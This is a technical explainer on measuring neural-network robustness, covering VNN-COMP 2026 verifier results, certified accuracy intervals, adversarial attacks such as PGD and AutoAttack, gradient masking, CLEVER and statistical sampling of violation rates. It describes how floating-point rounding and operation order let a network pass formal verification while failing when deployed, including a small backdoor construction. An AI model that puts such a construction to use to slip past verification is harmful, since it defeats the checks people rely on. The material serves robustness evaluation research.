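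Each network in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance family has 300 ReLU neurons, and splitting all of them would give $2^{300}$ cases, about $2\times10^{90}$. Verification originally took from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. α,β-CROWN now completes many of the proofs in about two seconds, because good bounds eliminate nearly all of the cases without checking them individually.

The difficulty also depends on how the weights express a function. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more unstable neurons, which makes the proof harder without changing the correct answer.

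### What current verifiers can decide

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools gained 10 points for a correct proof or violation, lost 150 for an incorrect result and got none for a timeout. α,β-CROWN won with 3,164 decided instances (93.8%), made up of 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, decided 3,108 (92.1%) and had no incorrect results. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 79.4% and 78.2%.

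The overall share hides large differences between benchmarks. The table shows α,β-CROWN on seven of them:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
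| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 | about 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to decide. The tool decided every instance for VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third undecided for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. This is partly because some VGGNet16 properties let only a single pixel change, while the transformer properties let every pixel change by up to 1/255. Transformers also contain operations, such as softmax, that are harder to bound than ReLU.

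These shares do not estimate how often α,β-CROWN would decide a randomly chosen region. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a basic bounding method could already verify, which makes it harder than an ordinary sample. The transformer benchmark also excludes every image on which PGD with 1,000 restarts found a violation. But the networks are often easier to verify than usual. The two transformers were shrunk to two or three layers to suit the verifiers, and they classify only about 60% of their unperturbed test images correctly. α,β-CROWN also solved all 1,080 safeNLP instances, which make up nearly a third of the 3,373 instances in total.

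Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives some idea of what splitting adds. After its PGD search, SuperSimple tries linear bounds once, without splitting, and stops if they fail. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. It ran without a graphics processor, so splitting may not account for the whole gap. Still, most of the violations in these benchmarks seem easy to find, unlike most of the proofs.

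Casadio and colleagues computed their CSat figures with Marabou, as did Flinkow and colleagues, but Marabou entered neither the 2025 nor the 2026 competition. Flinkow and colleagues chose it because it accepts a wider class of properties than some competing tools, so the ranking above doesn't show which tool would have suited them best.

### Timeouts turn CSat into an interval

Suppose that a verifier examines $N$ balls, proves the property for $V$ of them and leaves $U$ undecided. Each undecided ball may or may not contain a violation, so

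$$\frac{V}{N}\le\mathrm{CSat}\le\frac{V+U}{N}$$

A paper that reports only the share proved is giving the lower end.

The width can matter more than one might expect. For another benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional image classifiers by a method designed to make proofs easier. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The published "certified accuracy" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that the class stays the same throughout the ball. This is the lower end of CSat for true-label CR, and adding the timeouts gives the upper end:

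| Dataset and $\varepsilon$ | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04–72.62% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.49–36.83% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.81–30.17% | 28.35–32.36% |

In the first row, the wider network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points lower, but the upper end of its interval is two points higher, so it may be the more robust of the two. The intervals overlap in all three rows, so we can't be certain which network is more robust in any of them.

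More computing time narrows an interval from both sides, since each new proof raises the lower end and each new violation reduces the upper end, but the time needed can be large. The 2,994 timeouts in this experiment used about 35 days of running time in total and yielded no answers. A stronger attack can reduce the upper end in less time, but raising the lower end requires a proof.

### When a proof is wrong

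The lower end is valid only if the verifier is sound, and verifiers, like other software, have bugs. Testing them is hard because the correct answer is usually unknown. Ladner and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, which addresses this problem by planting violations that PGD has trouble finding. On its 60 instances, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, received one. A penalty can mean either that a tool gave a false proof or that it reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample, so the number of false proofs may be smaller.

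An error could go unnoticed on the transformer benchmark. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances, against 123 for α,β-CROWN. Under the rules, a proof is accepted unless another tool produces a violation, and none did. But the benchmark's proposers had already removed the images with violations that PGD could find, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The competition results are not enough to determine whether its 77 extra proofs are a real advance or a mistake.

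Even a verifier without bugs may prove a property that does not hold when the network runs on a computer. The proof treats the weights and outputs as real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited digits and require rounding after almost every operation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses this difference to attack verified networks. Jia and Rinard applied MIPVerify, a complete verifier, to robustly trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ran the same networks through five implementations of convolution in PyTorch.

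They started from an image that the network classified robustly according to MIPVerify. They darkened it until a further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would have made MIPVerify report a violation. Next they used MIPVerify to find the point with the smallest margin in the ball around the darkened image. Finally, they randomly nudged patches of pixels by about $2\times10^{-7}$ and kept the nudges that reduced the computed margin. For each of the five implementations, they found images that the running network misclassified, inside balls where MIPVerify had reported that no such image existed.

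Jia and Rinard also prove that practically every network has inputs that are only barely robust. If a continuous network classifies at least one input of a class robustly, and doesn't assign that class to every input, then for any $E>0$ there is an input whose worst-case margin lies strictly between 0 and $E$. This is because the worst-case margin varies continuously from a positive value at the robust input to a negative value elsewhere, so it must take every value in between. However small the rounding error is, some input therefore has a positive worst-case margin smaller than that error.

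Other failures come from the verifier itself. According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding problems in the optimisation software that some complete verifiers rely on. Bound propagation can avoid such problems by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound in this sense on ordinary processors.

Szász and colleagues object that this still gives a guarantee only about the real-valued network. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of operations, and parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. In double precision, evaluated from left to right, $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ equals 1, but $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ equals 0 because $2^{53}+1$ is not representable and rounds to $2^{53}$.

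It takes very little to turn this into a backdoor. Let $g$ be the sum of those three constants and change the tent to

$$f(x)=2g-0.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

In exact arithmetic $g=1$, which gives the network with $c=1.5$ and a minimum margin of 0.5. A verifier that adds the constants in the first order, with careful rounding, also gets exactly 1 and proves the property, so CSat is 100% for the verified network. If the deployed program adds them in the second order, $g$ is 0 and the deployed network violates the property at every input, with a margin of −0.5 or less.

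Szász and colleagues used this principle to build full-sized networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic. All the verifiers they tested failed to correctly bound the outputs of the deployed networks. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations can vary at random.

How much this matters depends on who chose the weights and the inputs. Jia and Rinard had to search for images on the boundary between two verdicts, and an ordinary test image should rarely fall there. For a network from a trusted source, one could require a proof that the margin is at least some small value, such as 0.001. This works if the total rounding error can be shown to stay below that value for every order of operations the hardware may use. Jia and Rinard reject ad hoc patches and parameter tuning as a defence against malicious inputs or weights, and requiring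 a margin of 0.001 would not stop the backdoor above, which shifts the margin by 2. Both papers describe networks that use integers or fixed-point numbers as more promising, because rounding is then absent or has a known limit.

Earlier editions of the competition accepted violations whose inputs lay slightly outside the region, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Since 2026 the input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but its violation can no longer refute another tool's proof. These rules make the results reproducible but do not guarantee that they hold on other machines. A longer-term goal is to require each verifier to output a proof that an independent program can check. This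 would catch bugs in the verifier, but the proof might not hold for the deployed network unless it also modelled the arithmetic of the machine running it.

### What CSat leaves out

Even a perfect proof covers only the balls around the chosen inputs. The network that Casadio and colleagues trained for LR satisfied SR around all 200 of its test images. If those images were a random sample, 1.5% of all similar images could still have violations in their balls, because a sample of 200 would then include none of them about one time in twenty. CSat gives no guarantee for images from a different source, such as a new camera.

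Another network trained the same way may also score very differently. Flinkow and colleagues report a CSat for CR of 46.0% ± 23.2 percentage points on MNIST for networks trained with their own method. The spread is presumably between repeated training runs.

Proofs about a whole input space are possible when it has few dimensions. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 tests whether safety conditions for controllers hold in every state within set limits. Each state is described by two to six numbers, and three tools decided all twelve instances. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and most of that input space is meaningless noise with no agreed label for a proof to refer to.

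CSat also doesn't measure how badly a ball fails. The tent's minimum margin is −0.5 at $c=0.5$ and −0.0001 at $c=0.9999$, but CSat is 0% for both. Verifiers often have this information. MIPVerify, for example, computes the minimum margin, but CSat uses only its sign. CSat also omits the distance from the centre to the nearest violation.

Finally, CSat does not distinguish rare violations from common ones, as the tent's scores at $c=0.5$ and $c=0.9$ showed. Some verifiers can return more than a yes or no. For certain networks, for example, NNV can construct the complete set of violations in a region, but CSat records only whether that set is empty.

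## How hard an attacker must work

Casadio and colleagues introduced CSec to measure how easily an attacker can find a violation, but for each input it records only whether one attack succeeded, not how many steps the attack needed. On the tent with $c=0.9$, PGD from $x=0.3$ first reaches a violation at its seventh step, so CSec is 100% if the attack stops after six steps and 0% if it takes seven.

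Attack cost can mean the distance between the original input and the violation, since people notice a larger change more easily. It can also mean the effort needed to find the violation, measured in steps, queries or computing time. A network can be hard to attack in one sense and easy in the other. Casadio and colleagues plot CSec against $\varepsilon$, which accounts for distance but not effort.

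### The distance to the nearest violation

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, start from own-answer CR under the L∞ distance. They define the pointwise robustness of a network at $\hat{x}$ as the radius at which CR begins to fail:

$$\rho(f,\hat{x})=\inf\{\varepsilon\ge 0 : \text{CR}(\varepsilon)\text{ fails at }\hat{x}\}$$

For the tent and its own property, $\rho$ at the centre is simply $c$. Two statistics then summarise $\rho$ over the distribution $D$ from which the inputs come. Adversarial frequency is

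$$\phi(f,\varepsilon)=\Pr_{\hat{x}\sim D}\left[\rho(f,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon\right]$$

and adversarial severity is

$$\mu(f,\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}\sim D}\left[\rho(f,\hat{x})\mid\rho(f,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon\right]$$

The frequency is the share of inputs that have a violation within $\varepsilon$. The severity $\mu$ is the average distance to the nearest violation among those inputs only, and a smaller $\mu$ is worse.

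Adversarial frequency corresponds to $1-\mathrm{CSat}$ for own-answer CR, and the two can differ only when violations begin exactly at the edge of the ball. The name is unfortunate, because the measure does not measure how often a user meets a violation. On the tent with $c=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the adversarial frequency is 100%, while the violation rate $p$ is 10%. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) gives the correct formula but describes it as how frequently adversarial samples occur under a given threshold, which a reader could easily take for $p$.

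Severity can mislead because it leaves out inputs that have no violation within $\varepsilon$. Suppose three images have their nearest violations at distances 2, 18 and 30, and $\varepsilon=20$. The frequency is two thirds and the severity is 10. If retraining the network changes the 18 to 22, the frequency falls to one third, but the severity drops to 2, which looks much worse although no image has become easier to attack. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, describe severity as the average minimum distance over all inputs, with no threshold, which is a different quantity from the one Bastani and colleagues defined. In the example, this average rises from 16.7 to 18, reflecting the improvement.

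Computing $\rho$ exactly is as hard as verification, so Bastani and colleagues approximate it. They search only the region in which every ReLU keeps the state it has at $\hat{x}$, which avoids splitting the ReLUs into cases. A linear program can then find the closest point in that region at which the second-ranked class scores as high as the first. To save time, they first solve the program without its inequalities, add those that the solution breaks, and repeat. This takes about 1.5 seconds per MNIST image, compared with more than two minutes for the full program. The nearest violation may lie outside this region or belong to a third class, in which case the method returns a distance that is too large or finds nothing. It can therefore underestimate adversarial frequency but never overestimate it.

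They compared the method with L-BFGS, the search that Szegedy and his co-authors had used, on a small MNIST classifier called LeNet. The radius was 20 brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.08 on the scale from 0 to 1. They then retrained LeNet for two rounds on the violations from each method:

| Network | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program | Severity by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
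| Original LeNet | 1.32% | 7.15% | 12.4 levels |
| Retrained on L-BFGS violations | 0.99% | 6.97% | 12.4 levels |
| Retrained on linear-program violations | 1.12% | 5.03% | 11.7 levels |

In the original network, at the same radius, the linear program found that 7.15% of the test images were vulnerable, while L-BFGS found 1.32%. A third method, which takes a single step of the full radius along the sign of the gradient, found one violation in the 10,000 test images, or 0.01%. The estimated share of vulnerable images thus depends on the search method, and the true share may be higher than all three estimates.

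Retraining on L-BFGS violations reduces the number of vulnerable images by a quarter in the L-BFGS column, but hardly at all when measured with the linear program. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the network overfitted to the violations that one algorithm finds. The same could be true of their own retrained network, because they measured its 5.03% with the method that had produced its training examples. But that network also improved under L-BFGS, from 1.32% to 1.12%, so at least part of the gain seems real. Its severity became slightly worse, from 12.4 to 11.7, perhaps for the reason given in the example with three images.

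A larger network for CIFAR-10 did far worse. It classified 91.3% of the test images correctly, but 61.5% of them had a violation within 20 levels, at an average distance of only 2.82. Retraining lowered the share with a violation to 59.6% and raised the average distance to 3.88.

### Robust accuracy at every radius

Both statistics still depend on a choice of $\varepsilon$. Plotting robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$ avoids this choice. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that stay correct under the attack. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy and falls as $\varepsilon$ grows. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) call it a security evaluation curve and summarise it by the area under it.

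The area has a simple meaning. Let $d_i$ be the distance to the closest violation that the attack finds for input $i$, with $d_i=0$ if the network misclassifies the input from the start. Each of the $N$ inputs adds $1/N$ to the curve until $\varepsilon$ reaches $d_i$, so

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}_{d_i>\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(d_i,\varepsilon_0)$$

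The area up to $\varepsilon_0$ is the average distance found, counting any distance above $\varepsilon_0$ as $\varepsilon_0$. This is close to Buzhinsky and colleagues' version of severity, except that the distances come from an attack.

The curves of two networks can cross, so a paper that reports a single radius can rank them in either order depending on the radius, even if its measurements are correct. When measured with L-BFGS, the LeNet retrained on linear-program violations was more robust than the other retrained network at small radii but slightly less robust at larger ones.

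The right-hand end of the curve is also a useful check on the attack. Every valid image lies within an L∞ distance of 0.5 from a uniform mid-grey image. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the grey image is therefore in every ball, and the network assigns it only one class. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy at this radius cannot be above 10%. If the accuracy measured under an attack is 40%, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. Cinà and colleagues point out that this failure can't be detected from a success rate at one small radius.

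### CLEVER and the trouble with estimated bounds

The distance to any violation an attack finds is an upper limit on $\rho$, because the nearest violation can be no further away. A guarantee needs a lower limit. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to provide one for large networks with a score they called CLEVER. At the time, verifiers could handle only very small networks.

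It starts from a theorem. Let $g_j(x)=f_y(x)-f_j(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class $y$ over class $j$, and let $L_j$ be the largest size of the gradient of $g_j$ anywhere within a radius $R$ of $\hat{x}$. By the same reasoning as for the certificates from LR, no violation lies closer than

$$\min_{j\ne y}\frac{g_j(\hat{x})}{L_j}$$

provided that this value is below $R$. (For L∞ distances, the size of a gradient is the sum of its absolute slopes.) For the tent with $c=0.9$, the lead is 0.9 and the slope never exceeds 1, which gives 0.9, exactly $\rho$.

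$L_j$ is hard to compute because it is a maximum over infinitely many points, so CLEVER estimates it from samples. For each rival class, Weng and colleagues computed gradients at 1,024 random points, kept the largest, and repeated this 500 times, for a total of 512,000 gradients. According to extreme value theory, the maxima of large samples, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three families of distributions. One of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper end. Weng and colleagues fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and used its upper end as their estimate of $L_j$.

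The CLEVER scores look plausible when compared with the results of the strong attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. On an MNIST network, the average L2 score was 0.721, and the attack found violations at an average distance of 1.500. On a CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 0.072 and 0.195. If CLEVER is right, the average distance to the nearest violation is between the two figures for each network.

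A true lower bound on the distance to the nearest violation can't exceed the distance to a violation already found. On Inception-v3, a large photograph classifier, CLEVER exceeded that distance for between 15% and 25% of the images, depending on the target class. On two other large networks, it did so for at most 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was usually small, but any excess means that the score was not a lower bound for that image. No one can tell whether it was a lower bound for the remaining images.

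Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a network, so that each pixel value is rounded up to the nearest of 255 levels. Digital pictures already have about that many levels, so the network's outputs hardly change. But a staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero. The estimate of $L_j$ is then zero too, and the CLEVER score rises to its cap $R$, the best possible value, even though the network is as fragile as before.

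The theorem does not cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also gives a version in which steep ramps replace the jumps. If the ramps take up a share $\delta$ of each step, their slope is $1/\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ therefore raises the true $L_j$ and makes it less likely that any sample lands on a ramp.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know what layers it has. They handle the staircase with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the staircase when computing the output but treats it as the identity when computing the gradient, because the rounded picture is nearly the same as the original. They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with two transformations that hide gradients. The average score against the second-ranked class was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102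 after reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and 0.115 after JPEG compression, so neither transformation produced a falsely high score.

This resolves the staircase case but not Goodfellow's general objection. He had already granted that a user who knows what is hiding the gradient can often work around it. He was more worried about the user who doesn't know, because CLEVER then returns a high score without any warning. The corrected score also isn't a bound for the network with its staircase. Rounding to 3 bits sends brightness 31 to 0 and brightness 32 to 32, so a change of one level in the picture can become a change of 32 levels in the network's input. CLEVER seems useful as a hint that a better attack may exist when its score is far below the distances found so far, but it shouldn't count as evidence that no violation lies closer.

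### Measuring the effort of the search

Effort depends first on what the attacker can access. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) distinguishes a white-box attacker, who has the network's weights and can compute gradients, from a black-box attacker, who can only send inputs and see the outputs. A black-box attacker may have unlimited queries or only a few, and may receive every class's score or only the predicted class. The same network can have a different CSec for each of these attackers.

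Even for white-box attacks, the number of iterations is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Cinà and colleagues instead count every forward and backward pass through the network, because some attacks make one of each per iteration, while others add restarts or tune their settings along the way.

Let $T_A(\hat{x})$ be the number of passes that attack $A$ makes before it first reaches a violation around $\hat{x}$, or infinity if it never does. For a budget of $b$ passes,

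$$\mathrm{CSec}_A(b)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{X}}\mathbb{I}_{T_A(\hat{x})>b}$$

The published score is one point on this curve, and so is the "constraint accuracy" that DL2's developers reported.

The curve is easy to work out for the tent with $c=0.9$, if PGD starts at a uniformly random point and takes steps of 0.1. With no steps at all, the attack succeeds only if the start is already a violation, which happens 10% of the time. Each step brings another tenth of the starting points across the boundary, so the chance of success is 50% after four steps and 100% after nine. How the attacker divides the budget matters as well. Suppose the attacker can examine nine points:

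| Use of nine points | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| Nine random points, no steps | 61.3% |
| Three random starts, two steps each | 65.7% |
| One random start, eight steps | 90.0% |

Long runs work better here because the gradient on the tent always points toward the peak. On a loss with many separate peaks, a single long run may climb the wrong one, so restarts are more useful.

One experiment with CLEVER shows that a defence can make violations take more computation to find without moving them much further away. The defence was defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the output probabilities of another, using a modified softmax. Fifty iterations of a close relative of PGD were not enough to attack the distilled networks reliably, so Weng and colleagues used 500 for MNIST and found a violation for every image. The strong L2 attack found violations at an average distance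 of 1.548, about 3% further than the 1.500 without distillation. A CSec measured at 50 iterations would have shown a much larger increase.

An attack's loss can level off while higher losses are still reachable. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with seven different step sizes on four networks trained for robustness. The loss usually stopped rising after a few iterations, below the level that a better search reached. A large number of iterations is therefore weak evidence that an attack is strong.

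Their own version, Auto-PGD (APGD), adapts the step size to the budget. It begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$, enough to cross the whole ball, and checks its progress at set times, which in a run of 100 iterations come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since that check and the step was not halved there. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. With a larger budget, APGD explores for longer, and the loss rises more slowly during that time but ends higher. Each point on APGD's curve therefore needs its own run, because the first 100 iterations of a run planned for 1,000 don't give the result of a run planned for 100.

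### When the attack has no useful gradient

If an attack fails to find a violation that exists, CSec is too high. Goodfellow defines gradient masking as any defence that works by making the gradient useless to attacks because it is too small, is too noisy or points in the wrong direction. It can be unintentional. *On Extensions of CLEVER* lists three common forms: layers without a usable derivative, outputs so extreme that the gradient rounds to zero, and a loss distorted close to each data point. The third resembles the tent, where PGD started at the exact centre never moves. The usual remedy is to shift the starting point slightly at random.

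Extreme outputs are a trap because they can arise from an ordinary choice of loss. Most PGD attacks use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability $p_y$ of the true class. If $z_i$ is the raw score of class $i$, the gradient is

$$\nabla\mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla z_i$$

When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is almost 1 and every other $p_i$ is almost 0, so both terms are nearly zero. L∞ attacks use only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient does not hinder them, but one that rounds to zero does. If the true class's logit exceeds every other by 110, the other probabilities are at most $e^{-110}$, about $2\times10^{-48}$, which is smaller than the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so PGD does not move.

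Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its gradients were zero in almost every coordinate, and 100 iterations of PGD were ineffective. When they divided all the scores by 10, 100 or 1,000, which leaves CR unchanged, PGD could find violations, and measured robust accuracy fell sharply, closer to its true value.

A loss based on the margin, $\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y$, avoids the softmax and is positive exactly when the network gives a wrong answer. It still depends on the scale of the scores, so Croce and Hein divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

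$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, and DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. If the true class scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4, the loss is $-3/6=-0.5$, and it stays −0.5 if all the scores are a thousand times larger.

The comparison covers losses and search methods on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. The table gives average robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The fixed-step row shows the version of PGD that did best most often.

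| Search | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed step $\varepsilon/4$ with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered the average by about five points, while replacing the fixed step with APGD lowered it by one or two. The loss seems to matter more than the details of the search, at least for these networks. The margin loss and DLR are close on average, but the margin loss was 21% worse on one network and never more than 5% better. A fixed step did better than APGD on some networks, mostly those with masked gradients, for which large steps of $2\varepsilon$ worked best.

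### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Since no single attack is reliable, Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to choose. Two are versions of APGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using a variant of DLR to target nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, is a different kind of white-box attack. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box search with 5,000 queries, so masked gradients do not affect it. At 100 iterations per run, the two APGD attacks alone need about 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes for an image that resists every run. The nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

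AutoAttack was run on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, most of them published at leading conferences. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but two networks, and more than 10% lower for 13. The developers of these defences had good reason to test them carefully, and some had tried to follow published evaluation guidelines. A CSec from one PGD run on a network that nobody else has attacked deserves at least as much doubt.

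Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench then covered more than 120 defended networks and listed two figures for each: the robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest known from any attack. If the second figure is lower, AutoAttack overstates that network's robustness by the difference. The same paper replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked combination of attacks with an automatic search over attacks and their settings.

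Automatic tools cannot anticipate every defence, so evaluators also design adaptive attacks for specific defences. BPDA is a simple example, because the evaluator must know which layer blocks the gradient and what to replace it with. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes this work as time-consuming and often far from obvious. A budget in passes or queries leaves out these hours of expert work, which may be the largest part of the effort of breaking an unfamiliar defence. The paper also proposes treating masking as a matter of degree and looking for a number that would indicate it, as accuracy on held-out data does for overfitting. An evaluator could then see when a high CSec needs checking before anyone builds an adaptive attack.

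### Testing the attacks themselves

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found five programming errors. Implementations of the same attack sometimes gave markedly different results, and only a few attacks consistently beat the rest.

AttackBench wraps the network in a program that counts forward and backward passes and stops the attack when it exceeds its budget. It also keeps the best violation the attack found, whereas many implementations return only the last point. Returning only the last point can change CSec. If PGD finds a violation at step 40 but has left it by step 100, CSec counts the input as secure.

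To grade an attack, AttackBench compares it with an imaginary best attack, which takes for each input the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found. Let $a$ be the network's ordinary accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ the radius at which this best attack brings robust accuracy to zero. If $S$ is the area under the attack's curve up to $\varepsilon_0$ and $S^*$ the area under the best attack's curve, the attack's local optimality is

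$$\xi=\frac{a\,\varepsilon_0-S}{a\,\varepsilon_0-S^*}$$

An attack that finds nothing within $\varepsilon_0$ leaves the curve flat at $a$, so $S=a\,\varepsilon_0$ and $\xi=0$. An attack that matches the best distance on every input has $\xi=1$. For example, if $a=0.9$, $\varepsilon_0=0.1$, $S=0.045$ and $S^*=0.03$, then $\xi=0.045/0.06=0.75$. Averaging $\xi$ over several networks gives global optimality, which guards against favoring attacks that happen to suit one network. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses these scores to choose an attack for robustness tests.

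The weak point is the imaginary best attack, which can't find closer violations than the attacks that went into it. If gradient masking hinders all of those attacks in the same way, they all find the same distant violations and score close to 1, even though much closer violations exist. For a small network, a complete verifier could supply the true distances instead, by testing smaller and smaller radii around each input until it proves that no violation remains.

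## How often a user meets a violation

An ordinary user meets a violation only when noise from the camera or scanner happens to produce one, whereas an attacker searches for them. The relevant number for that user is the violation rate $p(\hat{x})$, the probability that a point drawn uniformly from the ball around $\hat{x}$ is a violation. CAcc estimates the average of $1-p(\hat{x})$ over the test inputs. Each draw takes one run of the network and requires no gradient or verifier.

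### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose that $n$ independent draws from one ball include no violation. A ball with violation rate $p$ gives this result with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still gives it at least 5% of the time solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$, so

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If n independent random draws produce no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 draws without a violation, the rate may still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a service that handles a million similar pictures a day could have 3,000 violations a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million draws without a violation.

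If some of the $n$ draws hit violations, the estimate of the violation rate $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. As a fraction of a small $p$, this is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of violations in the sample. Estimating a small rate to within about 10% therefore takes around 100 violations, or $100/p$ draws. For a rate of one in a million, that is a hundred million runs of the network for a single ball.

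The draws can also come from many balls. If one draw from each of 10,000 balls gives no violation, the same formula bounds the average rate at 0.03%. The formula still applies because the chance of seeing no violation is the product of the terms $1-p(\hat{x})$, which is never more than $(1-\bar{p})^n$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average rate. But with only one draw per ball, the test would miss an image with a violation rate of 90% one time in ten.

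### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate rates that are far too small for plain sampling. They replace the yes-or-no condition with a number $s(x)$ that is zero or more exactly when $x$ is a violation. For own-answer CR, $s(x)$ is the highest score of any rival class minus the score of the class predicted at $\hat{x}$. They then choose rising levels $L_0<L_1<\dots<L_K$, with $L_0=-\infty$ and $L_K=0$, and write the small probability as a product of larger ones:

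$$p=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\left[s(x)\ge L_k\mid s(x)\ge L_{k-1}\right]$$

The method is called multilevel splitting, and Kahn and Harris used it in 1951 to estimate how many particles pass through a barrier. The version for networks chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw $N$ random points from the ball and compute $s$ at each.
2. Set the next level at the value that the top tenth of the points reach, or at 0 if that value is positive. Record the share of points at or above the level.
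3. Discard the other points and copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ points again.
4. Move each copy by $M$ small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or takes $s$ below the level. This spreads the copies over the part of the ball that lies above the level.
5. Return to step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the recorded shares.

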